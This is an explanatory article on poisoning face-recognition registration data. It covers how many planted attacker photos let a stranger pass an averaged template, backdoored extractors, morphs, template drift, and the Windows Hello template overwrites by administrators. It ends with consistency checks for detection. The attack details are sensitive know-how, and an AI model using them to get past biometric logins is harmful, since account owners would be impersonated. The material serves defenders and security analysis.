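# Detecting attacker photos planted in face-recognition registration data, and the limits of the detectors

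## How a photo planted at registration lets a stranger in

Face recognition automatically compares face images to decide whether they show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, banks use it to confirm a customer's identity, and offices use it to open doors. In verification, the simplest form, a person claims an account and the system compares their face only with the one registered for that account. In identification, the system searches everyone on file. Online services usually use verification for logins, and most of what follows concerns that case.

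To register with a face-recognition system, a new user uploads a few photos or looks into a camera while software takes them. This step is also called enrolment. The photos from which the system learns the user's face are that user's registration set, and every later decision about the account depends on them. If an attacker slips photos of his own face, called planted photos, into the set, the system may accept both people from then on. The owner still gets in as usual and has no reason to suspect anything. A planted photo can be an ordinary snapshot, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the system's software.

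How many such photos the attacker needs depends on what the system does with the set.

### From a photo to a decision

Registration and login begin with the same steps. In the workflow described in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024), software first finds the face in the picture and locates landmarks such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth. It then rotates and scales the face to put the landmarks in standard positions, and crops the picture. A neural network called the extractor turns the cropped face into an embedding, a list of numbers (often 128 or 512) that represents the image. Developers train the extractor in advance on a large collection of other people's photos, until embeddings of the same person are close together and embeddings of different people are far apart. The extractor can then handle faces that weren't in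 its training data, so a new user doesn't require a new extractor.

At registration the system stores a template for the user, which may be several embeddings or their average. At login it computes the embedding of the new image and compares it with the template, usually by cosine similarity. If each embedding is pictured as an arrow from a common origin, this is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the similarity exceeds a fixed match threshold, the system treats the two faces as the same person. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reduces such a system to two short procedures, one that stores an embedding and one that returns accept or reject.

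Two strangers' arrows are almost exactly at right angles. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, measured a median similarity of about 0.001 between different people for one modern extractor. Only one pair in a hundred scored above about 0.108. A space of several hundred dimensions has room for many nearly perpendicular directions, and training pushes different people's arrows into them.

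### What the error rates count

A match threshold produces two kinds of mistake. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of the same person that it rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the first and raises the second, so an operator normally chooses a tolerable false match rate, scores many pairs of different people, and sets the threshold that lets only that share through. Genuine users are then rejected at whatever false non-match rate results. Chen, Shen and colleagues surveyed 73 people who had used face recognition; 81% said that a system had at some time failed to recognise them, and 48% said that one had mistaken them for somebody else. The survey is small and relies on memory, but it is a useful corrective to vendors' accuracy figures above 99%.

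Paik and colleagues measured thresholds for four open extractors: 0.18 to 0.23 at a false match rate of one in a thousand, 0.23 to 0.29 at one in ten thousand, and 0.29 to 0.34 at one in a hundred thousand. *HYDRO* (2026), a paper on removing identity from face images, gives thresholds for the same three rates as cosine distances, which are 1 minus the similarity. Converted to similarities, its thresholds for ArcFace, a widely used extractor, are 0.24, 0.31 and 0.38. Both papers include a version of the extractor ElasticFace with the same design and training data, and their thresholds for it agree to within 0.02. A threshold of 0.35, used in the worked example below, is therefore realistic and fairly strict.

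A threshold applies only to one extractor and one way of preparing images. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) examined four threshold values that researchers had copied from paper to paper since 2021. The values were supposed to accept 1% of comparisons between different people. They accepted about 1% when faces were aligned and cropped, but between 2.3% and 5.4% when whole photographs were just shrunk to size.

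A detector that looks for planted photos has its own error rates, which are calculated over registration sets instead of single comparisons. Its detection rate is the share of poisoned sets that it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of genuine sets that it flags. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a service that takes in 100,000 honest registrations stops 1,000 honest people, however few attackers there are. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the rate of missed attacks equals the false alarm rate. This single number is convenient for comparing detectors, but few operators would want to run one at that threshold. Researchers also use the term for login, where it means the error rate at the threshold where the false match and false non-match rates are equal.

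### Three ways to use ten photos

Suppose a user has registered ten photos and the extractor has produced an embedding from each. The system can average the embeddings and compare each login image's embedding with the average. It can keep all ten and accept a login image whose embedding is close enough to any one of them. Or it can train a small classifier, a simple program that learns the boundary of the user's region of the space from the embeddings.

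*Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) compared one version of each rule on three extractors, with ten photos per user and more than 100,000 login attempts. The classifier was a one-class support vector machine, which is trained only on one user's images and draws a boundary around them. The figures are equal error rates at login.

| Extractor | Average | Closest match | Classifier |
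|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 0.9% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| VGG16 | 2.2% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3% | 1.9% | 1.7% |

The closest-match rule did worst on all three. It lets a genuine user's photo with glasses match an earlier photo with glasses, but each extra stored embedding also gives a stranger another chance to come close, so the threshold has to be stricter. The differences between the rules are modest here, and much larger in how a planted photo affects them.

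### How many planted photos it takes

The averaging rule allows an exact calculation if one simplifies the faces. Let all the owner's photos have the same embedding, an arrow $u$ of length one. Let all the attacker's photos have the embedding $v$, also of length one and at right angles to $u$. If a share $p$ of the registration set consists of planted photos, the average is

$$m = (1-p)\,u + p\,v .$$

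Because $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular, Pythagoras gives the length of $m$ as the square root of $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. The part of $m$ that points in the attacker's direction is $p$. The attacker's similarity to the template is the ratio of the two:

$$\cos(v, m) = \frac{p}{\sqrt{p^2 + (1-p)^2}} .$$

For the owner, the numerator has $1-p$ instead of $p$. With ten photos in the set, this gives the figures in the first two columns below. The figures in the last column don't rely on the assumption that all photos of one person coincide.

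| Planted photos of 10 | Attacker, ideal case | Owner, ideal case | Attacker, photos of one person vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.51 |

In the ideal case, with a threshold of 0.35, one or two planted photos out of ten are too few to let the attacker in, but three are enough. The owner's similarity is then still 0.92, so he will hardly notice a change. Both people pass with three to seven planted photos. Because the calculation is symmetrical, planting more than that locks the owner out. With eight, his similarity is only 0.24.

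When a service averages the registered photos, the attacker's similarity score depends on the share of them that he planted. Three planted photos among thirty give him a score of 0.11, the same as one among ten, so he has to plant more photos if the owner has registered more genuine ones. The closest-match rule doesn't offer this protection, because the attacker's login photo only has to resemble one planted photo, however many genuine photos the owner has supplied. In the ideal case, the login photo and the planted photo have a similarity of 1.

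In the ideal case, no averaged template admits both people once the operator raises the threshold above 0.71, the cosine of 45 degrees, but the system would reject too many genuine users well before that point. Dai and colleagues obtained two thresholds for one extractor at the same nominal false match rate of one in a million. The threshold was 0.34 when the test people overlapped heavily with those in the extractor's training data, and 0.53 after they removed the overlapping people. On the remaining people, the lower threshold rejected 4.7% of genuine comparisons and the higher one 19.1%. Going by the ideal case, raising the threshold from 0.34 to 0.53 would increase the number of planted photos an attacker needs only from three to four. That is very little protection for so many more rejections, although Dai and colleagues compared single images, and averaged templates usually reject fewer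 genuine users.

Two simplifications in this geometry pull in opposite directions. Real photos of one person do not coincide. Lighting, age and the angle of the head all move the embedding. The figures of Paik and colleagues give an idea of how much: at a false match rate of one in a hundred thousand, ElasticFace accepted 99.6% of genuine pairs in a standard collection of celebrity photos, but only 91.7% in a test that pairs frontal views with profiles. To see what such variation does to the attack, suppose that any two photos of the same person have a similarity $c$, while those of different people remain at right angles. With $k$ planted photos and $n$ genuine ones, a fresh photo of the attacker then scores

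$$\frac{k\,c}{\sqrt{k\,(1+(k-1)\,c) + n\,(1+(n-1)\,c)}}$$

against the average. The last column of the table uses $c = 0.6$, an assumed value. The attacker now needs four photos instead of three to pass 0.35. The owner, who would score 0.75 against a clean template, still scores 0.61 against the one with four planted photos.

The other simplification, the right angle, favours the defender because some strangers look alike. Dai and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.108 for a pair at the 99th percentile. If we assume again that each person's photos coincide, two planted photos out of ten give an attacker from such a pair a similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.24 in the perpendicular case. A sibling could be closer still. The table therefore gives the order of magnitude, a few photos in ten under averaging, but can't reliably show whether an attacker needs two photos or three. It also doesn't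 cover systems that weight photos by quality or discard some before averaging.

Classifiers have no comparable formula, since the result depends on the boundary the classifier learns. But the classifier is trained to treat every photo in the registration set as a correct example of the user, so a planted photo counts as much as a genuine one.

### The attack in an experiment

Cole, Newman and Lin (2021) tested this last arrangement in *A New Facial Authentication Pitfall and Remedy in Web Services*. They used FaceNet, an extractor that Google developed in 2015, already trained on 3.3 million photos of about 9,000 people. A support vector machine then sorted FaceNet's embeddings by user. The faces came from two collections. FEI has 200 people, photographed mostly against white backgrounds with varying poses and expressions. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) has celebrity photos from all kinds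 of settings, and the experiment used the 158 people with at least ten photos each.

The researchers divided each collection into three equal groups: victims, attackers and bystanders. Each attacker had one victim, giving about 67 pairs in FEI and 53 in LFW. Each user registered with ten photos, and the researchers replaced some of the victim's ten with the attacker's, varying the number from trial to trial. They chose attackers either at random, so that the attacker could differ from the victim in sex, age and race, or as look-alikes, who resembled the victim as closely as a brother might. They then presented photos of all three groups to the system and counted how often it gave each photo the intended name.

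The attacker's success grew with the number of planted photos. When five of the ten registration photos were planted, the system recognised the attacker as the victim more than 90% of the time, in both collections and for both kinds of attacker. It still recognised the victims and bystanders, so an operator watching recognition rates would have seen nothing unusual. In some cases it recognised the attacker more easily than it did the victim. Beyond five planted photos, overall accuracy began to fall. The position of the planted photos among the ten made no difference.

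Look-alikes had no significant advantage over random attackers, although in the calculation above a resemblance of 0.108 helped nearly as much as an extra photo. The difference probably comes from how the experiment defined success. The classifier picks the registered user whose photos a face resembles most, and only the victim's name has photos of the attacker filed under it. Clearing a match threshold is harder. The 90% figure is good evidence that planted photos work against this kind of classifier, but not that they work as often against a system that averages embeddings and rejects faces below a threshold.

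A simpler explanation of the result than Cole and colleagues' own is that the classifier learned two separate clusters under one name. When they reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and plotted them, the attackers' photos tended to form clusters apart from the victims'. Cole and colleagues suppose instead that the extractor, given two faces under one name, builds embeddings from the features the two people share. Their explanation is doubtful because an extractor cannot do this once its training is over. It computes each photo's embedding separately, without using the name or the other photos in the set. The difference matters for detection. Comparing the photos with one another would reveal little if the two faces had merged in the embeddings, whereas faces that remain apart leave a visible gap in the registration set. Cole and colleagues then trained a detector for poisoned sets, starting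 from their own explanation.

They also tried the idea on BioID, a live commercial face-login app. A woman registered her face to an account in front of the camera, and then a man registered his to the same account. Afterwards both could log in, even though they did not look alike. The test involved only one account and one pair of people, and nobody intercepted any data. It does not show how often such an attack would succeed or whether it would work on the app's present version.

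### Poisoning the extractor instead

Computer scientists classify planted photos as data poisoning, the corruption of data from which a system learns. The term also covers a quite different attack, which corrupts the data used to train the extractor itself. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added mislabelled images to a training collection of about 600,000. Five were enough to make the trained network identify inputs resembling one particular image as a person the attacker chose. With around 50, the network identified inputs containing a particular pattern, such as a certain pair of glasses, as the chosen person in more than 90% of attempts.

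Fifty images in 600,000 is a far smaller share than three in ten, but the attacker has to reach the training data, which the company that builds the extractor usually holds. To plant a registration photo, he only has to reach one user's registration. A planted photo lets one stranger into one account and leaves the extractor sound, whereas a poisoned extractor misbehaves for anyone who presents the right cue. Inspecting a user's registration photos can't reveal the poisoned training images, because those images never enter the registration set. The inspection also needs a sound extractor, because it relies on the embeddings to tell two people apart.

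### What each attack leaves in the registration set

*Attacks Against Face Recognition Systems* (Maple, Epiphaniou and Leyva, 2023), a research review for the Alan Turing Institute, sorts attacks by their target: the image shown to the camera, the template, the model, the hardware, or the transmission and storage of data. Planted photos fall into more than one group because they typically arrive through a weakness in transmission and then corrupt the template.

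Sorting attacks by the evidence they leave is more useful to someone building a detector. The obvious defence is a consistency check, which tests whether all photos in a registration set show one person. It suits the attack that Cole and colleagues tried, in which one set contains two nearly perpendicular groups of embeddings. If an attacker replaces every photo, however, the set is consistent but shows the wrong person. To detect this, the service needs a trusted reference, an image of the user obtained by a route the attacker does not control, such as the chip of a passport.

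Other attackers avoid the gap between the two groups. A morph is a face image blended from two people so that it matches both. If the two people's embeddings are perpendicular and the morph's embedding lies halfway between them, its similarity to each is 0.71, which can pass for ordinary variation between photos. Chen, Shen and colleagues devised an attack in which an insider registers his own face while wearing a specially designed item, and other people can later log in as him by wearing the same item. Lovisotto and colleagues studied a slower method that exploits template updates, in which many systems add new images of a user to the template after registration to keep up with a changing face. Their attacker submits a series of images, each close enough to the current template to be accepted, and gradually moves the template towards his own face.

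| Attack | What the attacker changes | Trace in the registration set |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's plain photos | Some of the owner's photos give way to the attacker's, or the attacker's join them | Two groups of embeddings, nearly at right angles |
| Full replacement | All photos show the attacker | No disagreement within the set; a trusted reference does not match it |
| Blended or disguised images | One or more photos contain a morph or a face with a special item | Little or no gap between embeddings; possible signs of editing, or the item itself, in the image |
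| Slow drift through updates | The original photos stay; later images move towards the attacker | Small steps in a steady direction; the newest images lie far from the first |
| Template written into storage | The attacker overwrites the stored numbers and leaves the photos alone | None in the photos; a template recomputed from them differs from the stored one |

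## Controlling how registration photos reach the system

A consistency check misses an attacker who replaces every photo in a registration set, and it never runs if the attacker writes a template directly into the database. A better comparison method would not help against either attack, so the operator has to control how photos reach the system and who can access the template database.

Full replacement is risky for the attacker because it locks the owner out, and the owner may complain. That risk disappears when the attacker opens a new account in somebody else's name, because the victim never tries to log in.

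| Point on the route | What the attacker needs | What stops him | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | A place in front of it, with or without a picture or mask | A liveness check, or a member of staff who watches | His own live face |
| App | Control of the phone or computer that runs it | Detection of injected video | His own live face; any file, if the service accepts uploads |
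| Network | A position from which he can alter traffic | Encryption, and a signature added at capture | Images that were false before the app sent them |
| Server | The user's password, a careless help desk or a bribed employee | A second proof of identity before anyone changes the photos, and a message to the owner | An insider who can approve changes |
| Database | Administrator rights | Signed templates, with the signing key on another system | Someone who controls both systems |

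Attacks in the server row deserve more attention than they usually get, because they require no technical skill. In the BioID test, a man registered his face to a woman's existing account. A service can require the password and a match with the registered face before it accepts new photos, then notify the owner at an address that nobody can change in the same session. This inconveniences genuine users who have lost both phone and password. They need a recovery procedure that is as strict as the normal one, or attackers will use it.

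Network encryption stops an outsider on the user's Wi-Fi from swapping the registration photo. But encryption begins only after the app has the photo, so malware on the phone can swap it first. If the camera hardware can sign photos, the signature would protect them over more of their route to the system.

### Live faces and injected video

A liveness check looks for signs that the camera sees a living person and not a print, a screen or a mask. Specialists call these fakes presentation attacks. Some products analyse depth or skin texture to detect them, and others ask the user to turn their head. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds in false data behind it. According to ID Tech's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks*, attackers often do this through a smartphone emulator or a virtual camera, which is a program that other programs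 treat as a camera. Because injected video can show a very convincing live person, injection detectors mainly check where the data came from, for instance whether a physical camera delivered it and whether the app is running on a real phone.

In 2021 Omer Tsarfati of the security company CyberArk reported that Windows Hello, Microsoft's face login, accepted facial data from an outside source in place of the built-in camera. Microsoft's first countermeasures limited the attack but did not fully prevent it, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric spoof of Windows Hello not really resolved*.

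An attacker who registers his own face passes both checks, because his face is live and the camera is real. Neither check could be expected to stop the man in the BioID test. The checks are still useful because, if they work, they block morphs and digitally altered images, which have to enter as a file, a print or a screen. The attacker can then use only his own face, perhaps with something worn on it. Of these options, his plain face is the easiest for a consistency check to tell apart from the owner's. He or an accomplice also has to appear on camera, which gives the service a picture of someone involved.

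A service that lets users upload photos from their gallery gives up most of this, because a liveness check has no live capture to examine. Requiring live capture, though, will probably cause trouble for new users who register in dim rooms. Microsoft's *Expand passwordless access with confidence* (2026) reports that users said face login often failed in low light.

Standards for liveness checks are well established, while those for injection detection are recent. The European standards body CEN published its technical specification CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, on 26 November 2024. It covers data injected between the capture of an image and its processing. It excludes presentation attacks, which the older ISO/IEC 30107 standards cover, as well as attacks elsewhere in the system and the evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms.

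The worldwide counterpart, ISO/IEC 25456, was still in development in July 2026 and seemed likely to grade attacks by difficulty, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. Publication is planned for 2027. Because injection attacks involve both biometrics and information security, ISO set up a joint group of specialists from the two fields, which took the European text as its starting point, Biometric Update's *ISO biometric injection attack detection standard on the way* reported. The first working draft, ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), went out for comment in April 2025. Meanwhile, the testing laboratory iBeta began testing products against the European specification in June 2026, as described in Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099*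 (2026).

Qualified trust service providers, which issue electronic signatures and certificates under EU law, must complete tests of presentation attacks, injection attacks and matching accuracy by the end of 2026, according to *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* (Singal, 2026). These tests don't cover the whole route a registration photo takes into the system. Even the general ISO/IEC (2025) standard for security evaluations of biometric systems leaves out requirements on databases and communication channels. A system can therefore do well in tests of liveness and injection detection even if any administrator can rewrite its stored templates, so someone judging a product should ask about storage separately.

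### Having someone watch

In supervised capture, a staff member takes the photos or watches the user take them, and usually compares the user with an identity document. If the office uses its own camera and computer, an attacker has to tamper with equipment on the premises to inject video. If staff take the photo, the user can't submit a blended one.

Tests of Windows Hello for Business, the company version of Microsoft's login, show the risks of unsupervised registration. The German security firm ERNW ran the tests for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which published the results in July 2026. According to SC Media's *German government report details Windows Hello for Business biometric security limitations* (2026), the testers registered with a facial mask and then logged in with it. In other trials, after someone registered wearing a scarf or glasses, a different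 person was able to log in. A clerk supervising registration would have noticed the mask and could have asked the person to remove the scarf.

The scarf result also matters for detection, because a careless registration let a stranger in, as a planted photo would, even though there was no attacker. It suggests that supervision may help genuine users too. Most checks cause more wrongful rejections, but a clerk who gets a clear, well-lit photo at registration probably prevents some later.

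Supervising registration in person is expensive. If each appointment takes ten minutes, 100,000 registrations require almost 17,000 hours of staff time, and users have to travel. A video call costs less, but it relies on the user's own camera, so injection is possible again. Supervision also does little about a clerk who takes bribes or fails to notice that the applicant only resembles the photo on the document. For most online services, supervision makes sense only for valuable accounts or for registrations that another check has already flagged.

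### When an administrator can rewrite the template

ERNW's work on Windows Hello for Business is another well-documented example of the attack on the database. The system lets employees log in with a face, fingerprint or PIN. ERNW's *Windows Hello for Business* explains that the face only unlocks a cryptographic key stored on the computer. The computer signs its login request with this key, and the company's login server checks the signature. The server receives no information about whose face unlocked the key.

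The computer stores the face templates in an encrypted database, but it also holds everything needed to derive the encryption key. A local administrator, meaning anyone with full control of that computer, can therefore read and change the templates. The database has a checksum to reveal tampering, but the same key protects the checksum, so it doesn't stop an administrator either.

ERNW demonstrated two attacks that require administrator rights on the victim's computer. Face Swap, shown in July 2025, let two people registered on the same computer open each other's accounts with their own faces. Faceplant, which ERNW presented at the Black Hat conference in August 2025, worked even if the attacker had never registered on the victim's computer, because he could bring a template of his face from another machine. In both attacks, the attacker looks into the camera as himself, so a liveness check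 would find a live face.

Microsoft replied that the attacker must already have administrative access, according to TechSpot's *New Faceplant attack exposes serious flaw Windows Hello*. The objection has some force, because someone with full control of a computer can do a great deal of harm without touching the face database, such as by installing spyware and waiting for the victim to log in. But a local administrator's rights are supposed to end at that computer, while the victim's account also gives access to the company's network. A planted template lets the attacker log in to that account at any time, without the victim present.

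Microsoft's remedy is Enhanced Sign-in Security (ESS), which runs the face-matching software in a part of memory that the rest of Windows cannot reach. According to Microsoft's *Windows Hello Enhanced Sign-in Security*, the camera sends its images directly to this area, and the keys that encrypt the templates never leave it. Biometric Update's *Security researchers find biometrics vulnerability in Windows Hello for Business* confirms that ESS blocks the attack.

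Many computers can't use ESS, however, because it requires a suitable infrared camera, particular chipsets and firmware that the manufacturer has prepared. Tillmann Osswald, one of the two ERNW researchers, said that computers without Intel chips may lack a secure camera sensor, and that some fairly recent AMD machines don't qualify. ESS is on by default in Copilot+ PCs, Microsoft's category of computers built for AI features, although some of those lack a built-in sensor that supports it. External cameras don't work with ESS. Users who want to log in with one can switch ESS off in the settings, so a company that relies on ESS should check that it is still on.

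Switching ESS on deletes the existing face registrations, so everyone who uses the computer has to register again. This is annoying but sensible, because an old template might have been planted. A company that upgrades a thousand computers then has to carry out a thousand new registrations, and these need the same care as the first ones because an attacker could try to exploit any of them.

ERNW did not expect Microsoft to fix the standard version. Based on ERNW's explanation, moving the templates into the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that guards keys, would not solve the problem, although news reports said it might. The computer has to read the templates before the user has supplied any secret, so an administrator could make the chip release them too. The researchers think the only real solution is to derive the cryptographic key from the user's biometric data, which would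 require a massive overhaul of the system. This is hard because the key must be the same every time, and two scans of one face are never identical.

Later changes don't address that design problem. An update in August 2026 extended ESS to compatible external fingerprint readers but not to external cameras, according to Windows Central's *Windows Hello vs. Enhanced Sign-in Security* (2026). In April 2026, STAR Labs' *Windows Hello* (2026) listed an official fix for another local bypass that requires high privileges. It attributes that bypass to faulty input checking, so the fix probably doesn't affect Faceplant. In November 2026, Microsoft announced two features that may help indirectly. New event logs record whether someone unlocked a computer with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN, which could expose a face login while the owner was away. Windows will also ask for the PIN after a restart before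 it accepts a face, so a planted template alone won't open a computer that has just started.

For companies without ESS, the BSI considers a sufficiently long PIN safer than face login against an attacker with administrator rights, according to the summary of its report in FAME Systems' *Windows Hello Under the Microscope* (2026). A PIN adds a secret that the computer doesn't already contain. However, *Windows Hello and BitLocker PIN Lockout Bypass* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that security researchers have bypassed the limit on wrong PIN guesses on some PCs that they could physically handle. Without that limit, a program can try all 10,000 four-digit PINs, so length matters more. TU Berlin's *Windows-Sicherheit* (2026) also recommends longer PINs.

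The BSI also advises companies to register only one Windows Hello user per computer. This removes the second template that Face Swap depends on, but it doesn't stop Faceplant, where the template comes from elsewhere.

An online service, unlike a single PC, can keep the signing key on a separate machine. A signing server can sign every template at registration, and the login server can then refuse any template without a valid signature. A database administrator could still delete templates but could no longer create ones that the login server would accept. The signature has to cover the account name and a version number as well as the template. Otherwise, he could swap signed templates between accounts or restore an old template that the owner has replaced. Signing hardly affects genuine users, because it doesn't depend on what anyone's face looks like. It doesn't stop an attacker who gets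 his photos in through the regular registration procedure, since the signing server will sign his template like any other.

### What to keep, and when to look at it again

Once the template exists, a service can delete the photos. Many people would want it to, because thieves who copy the database would then get lists of numbers instead of named faces. But deleting the photos also removes evidence. If the service has kept only an average embedding, nobody can later establish whether it came from one person or two. If it has kept a separate embedding for each photo, it can repeat the consistency check, but only with the extractor that produced them. If it has kept the photos, it can also search them for signs of editing, apply a newer extractor, or recompute a template to see whether somebody has overwritten the stored one.

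A reasonable compromise is to encrypt the photos under a key that the login system doesn't have, record every access and set a deletion date. A service that wants to be able to repeat any check must at least keep the separate embeddings. Keeping the photos also lets a service recompute its templates when it changes extractors, and run its checks at the same time. Embeddings from different extractors aren't comparable, so a service that has deleted the photos must ask all its users to register again.

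How much such a recheck could find depends on whether images that fool one extractor also fool later ones. The best evidence comes from *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021), which studies the reverse case, where the people who alter the images want privacy. They use tools such as Fawkes and LowKey to make barely visible changes to their photos before posting them online. If a company collects these photos to build a face-recognition system, the changes are meant to stop the system from recognising the same people in ordinary pictures.

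Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested this with more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. In each run, one celebrity played the user, and the researchers altered every photo of that person that the system learned from. They averaged the results over 20 such users. The tools worked against an older extractor, with the system misidentifying protected users in 55% to 77% of attempts, compared with 8% for unprotected users. The researchers then trained the extractor further on altered photos of other people, which anyone could produce with the public tools. After that, protected users were no harder to recognise than anyone else. When a detector trained on photos of just 25 people was applied to photos of 20 others, 99.8% of the photos it flagged were altered (its precision), and it flagged 99.8% of the altered photos (its recall).

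A company could also succeed by waiting for a newer extractor. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially affected only the extractor its developers had targeted. An April 2021 update completely defeated a newer target extractor and also defeated several others, but it failed against MagFace, which had appeared a month earlier. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI, that the researchers had adapted to faces.

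The reason is that the user has to choose an alteration before posting a photo and can't change it once a company has a copy. The company chooses its extractor afterwards and can choose again every year, so it needs to find only one that the photo doesn't fool. Switching to a better tool later didn't protect users either. When half of a user's photos carried the old Fawkes alteration and half the new one, the error rate was only 6% against the extractor that the new version had defeated.

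Like the user, an attacker who plants an altered image in a registration set can test it against current extractors but not against those that developers will train in three years. An operator who has kept the photos should therefore recheck old registrations whenever a clearly better extractor becomes available. If a new altering tool becomes public, the operator can also train a detector on its output and use it to search the archive.

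The comparison is inaccurate in several ways. A company that collects photos from the web loses little by waiting, because faces change slowly and old photos remain useful, but a login service that discovers a planted photo after three years has given the attacker access for all that time. Rechecking can't replace a check at registration, though it limits the damage and may show which logins to investigate.

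The attacker also knows more than the privacy-minded user, who never finds out whether the alteration worked. The attacker can check by trying to log in. If he fails, he may be able to plant another image, and he chooses what to show the camera only after seeing how the system reacts. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' argument excludes the corresponding case, in which people alter their appearance at the moment of recognition and can adapt because the defender has to commit first.

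Their result also concerns small alterations that exploit weaknesses of particular extractors. An ordinary photo of the attacker contains no such alterations, and today's extractors already distinguish it from the owner's photos. A morph contains features of both people, so there is less reason to expect that it will stop working as extractors improve. If the attacker replaces the whole set, every photo shows the same person, so even a much better extractor will not reveal a mismatch among them.

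False alarms also do more harm here than in the privacy setting, where each one makes the company discard one usable picture. If a service with a million accounts rechecks them at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it flags about 1,000 genuine customers, some of whom have logged in without trouble for years. Locking them all out would be disproportionate. Asking each for a new live photo at the next login would be gentler, but the next person to log in to a poisoned account may be the attacker, who would then register his face again. The service therefore also has to ask for proof that the attacker is unlikely to have, such as an identity document to compare with the new photo.

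## Comparing the photos with one another and with a trusted reference

A consistency check needs only the embeddings, which the system has to compute anyway, and comparing ten embeddings takes far less time than computing one. A service can therefore run the check on every registration before it stores a template.

The software should first reject photos in which it may have picked the wrong face. If a friend is standing behind the user, it may pick the friend's face in some photos, so that a genuine registration set contains two people. In *Different Defects, Different Effects*, Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026) searched an already cleaned collection of 5.2 million training photos for remaining errors. They call an image ambiguous if the second-largest face has more than 15% of the area of the largest. The software can ask for another picture at this point, which takes the user a few seconds.

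Near-copies also need attention, because ten successive frames of one video match almost perfectly but are hardly better evidence than one. When Dias and colleagues choose photos to represent a person, they skip any photo with a similarity of 0.90 or more to one already chosen.

### Four rules

Let $e_1, \dots, e_m$ be the embeddings of the $m$ photos, each scaled to length one, and let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity of photos $i$ and $j$. Each of the following rules reduces the set to one score and raises an alarm if the score is below a threshold. The simplest takes the lowest similarity over all pairs:

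$$S_{\text{pair}} = \min_{i<j} s_{ij} .$$

Another rule compares each photo with the average of the others and keeps the worst result. The sum of the other embeddings points in the same direction as their average, so the formula can use the sum:

$$S_{\text{average}} = \min_i \cos\Big(e_i, \sum_{j \neq i} e_j\Big) .$$

The operator can also find the most central photo $c$, which has the highest total similarity to the rest, and measure every other photo against it:

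$$c = \arg\max_i \sum_{j \neq i} s_{ij}, \qquad S_{\text{centre}} = \min_{j \neq c} s_{cj} .$$

Finally, a program can divide the set into two groups $A$ and $B$ and look for the division with the lowest average similarity between the groups:

$$S_{\text{split}} = \min_{A,B} \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|} \sum_{i \in A} \sum_{j \in B} s_{ij} .$$

Ten photos can be divided into two groups in only 511 ways, so the program can try them all. For much larger sets, a clustering algorithm finds a good division without trying every one.

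The rules differ mainly in how they treat genuine users with awkward photos. The lowest-pair rule depends on two pictures, so one profile view and one dim frontal view can trigger a false alarm, and each additional pair adds another chance of this. The most central photo is usually typical, and measuring against it avoids comparing the two awkward pictures with each other, so at the same threshold this rule never raises more false alarms than the lowest-pair rule. Splitting the set reduces the effect of any single bad comparison if both groups contain several photos.

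### Ten photos, some of them planted

Suppose again that two photos of the same person have a similarity of 0.6 and two photos of different people a similarity of 0. Ten photos form 45 pairs. If $k$ of the photos are planted, $k(10-k)$ of the pairs contain one photo of the owner and one of the attacker.

| Planted photos of 10 | Pairs joining two people | Average of all 45 pairs | Lowest pair | Lowest similarity to the average of the others |
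|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.45 |

Averaging the similarity of all pairs hides a single planted photo. The nine pairs that include it have a similarity of 0, but the other 36 are ordinary, so the average only falls from 0.60 to 0.48. An honest user whose photos vary a little more than usual could have the same average. The lowest similarity of any pair, by contrast, falls to 0.

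This matters most under the closest-match rule, where the attacker needs only one planted photo. Against an averaged template the attacker needs about four, and with that many, more than half of all pairs of photos show two different people.

Each rule needs its own threshold, even with the same extractor. Comparing each photo with the average of the others (last column) exposes one planted photo very clearly. With five, the average for each planted photo includes the other four, which raises the score back to 0.45. An operator who reused the login system's match threshold of 0.35 would accept this set, even though half its photos are the attacker's. Clean sets score 0.75 under this rule, so a threshold of 0.6 would reject this set.

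The most central photo and the best split both give a score of 0 for every number of planted photos in the table. With real photos, however, siblings may score well above 0, and some genuine pairs score well below 0.6.

### Which of the two is the owner?

If five of the ten photos are planted, the set splits into two equal groups. The check can detect that there are two people, but the similarities between photos don't show which one is the owner. If seven are planted, the owner's three photos are the outliers, and a program that automatically deletes outliers would delete them and leave the account to the attacker. A service should therefore stop the whole registration when the check fails, rather than try to repair the set automatically.

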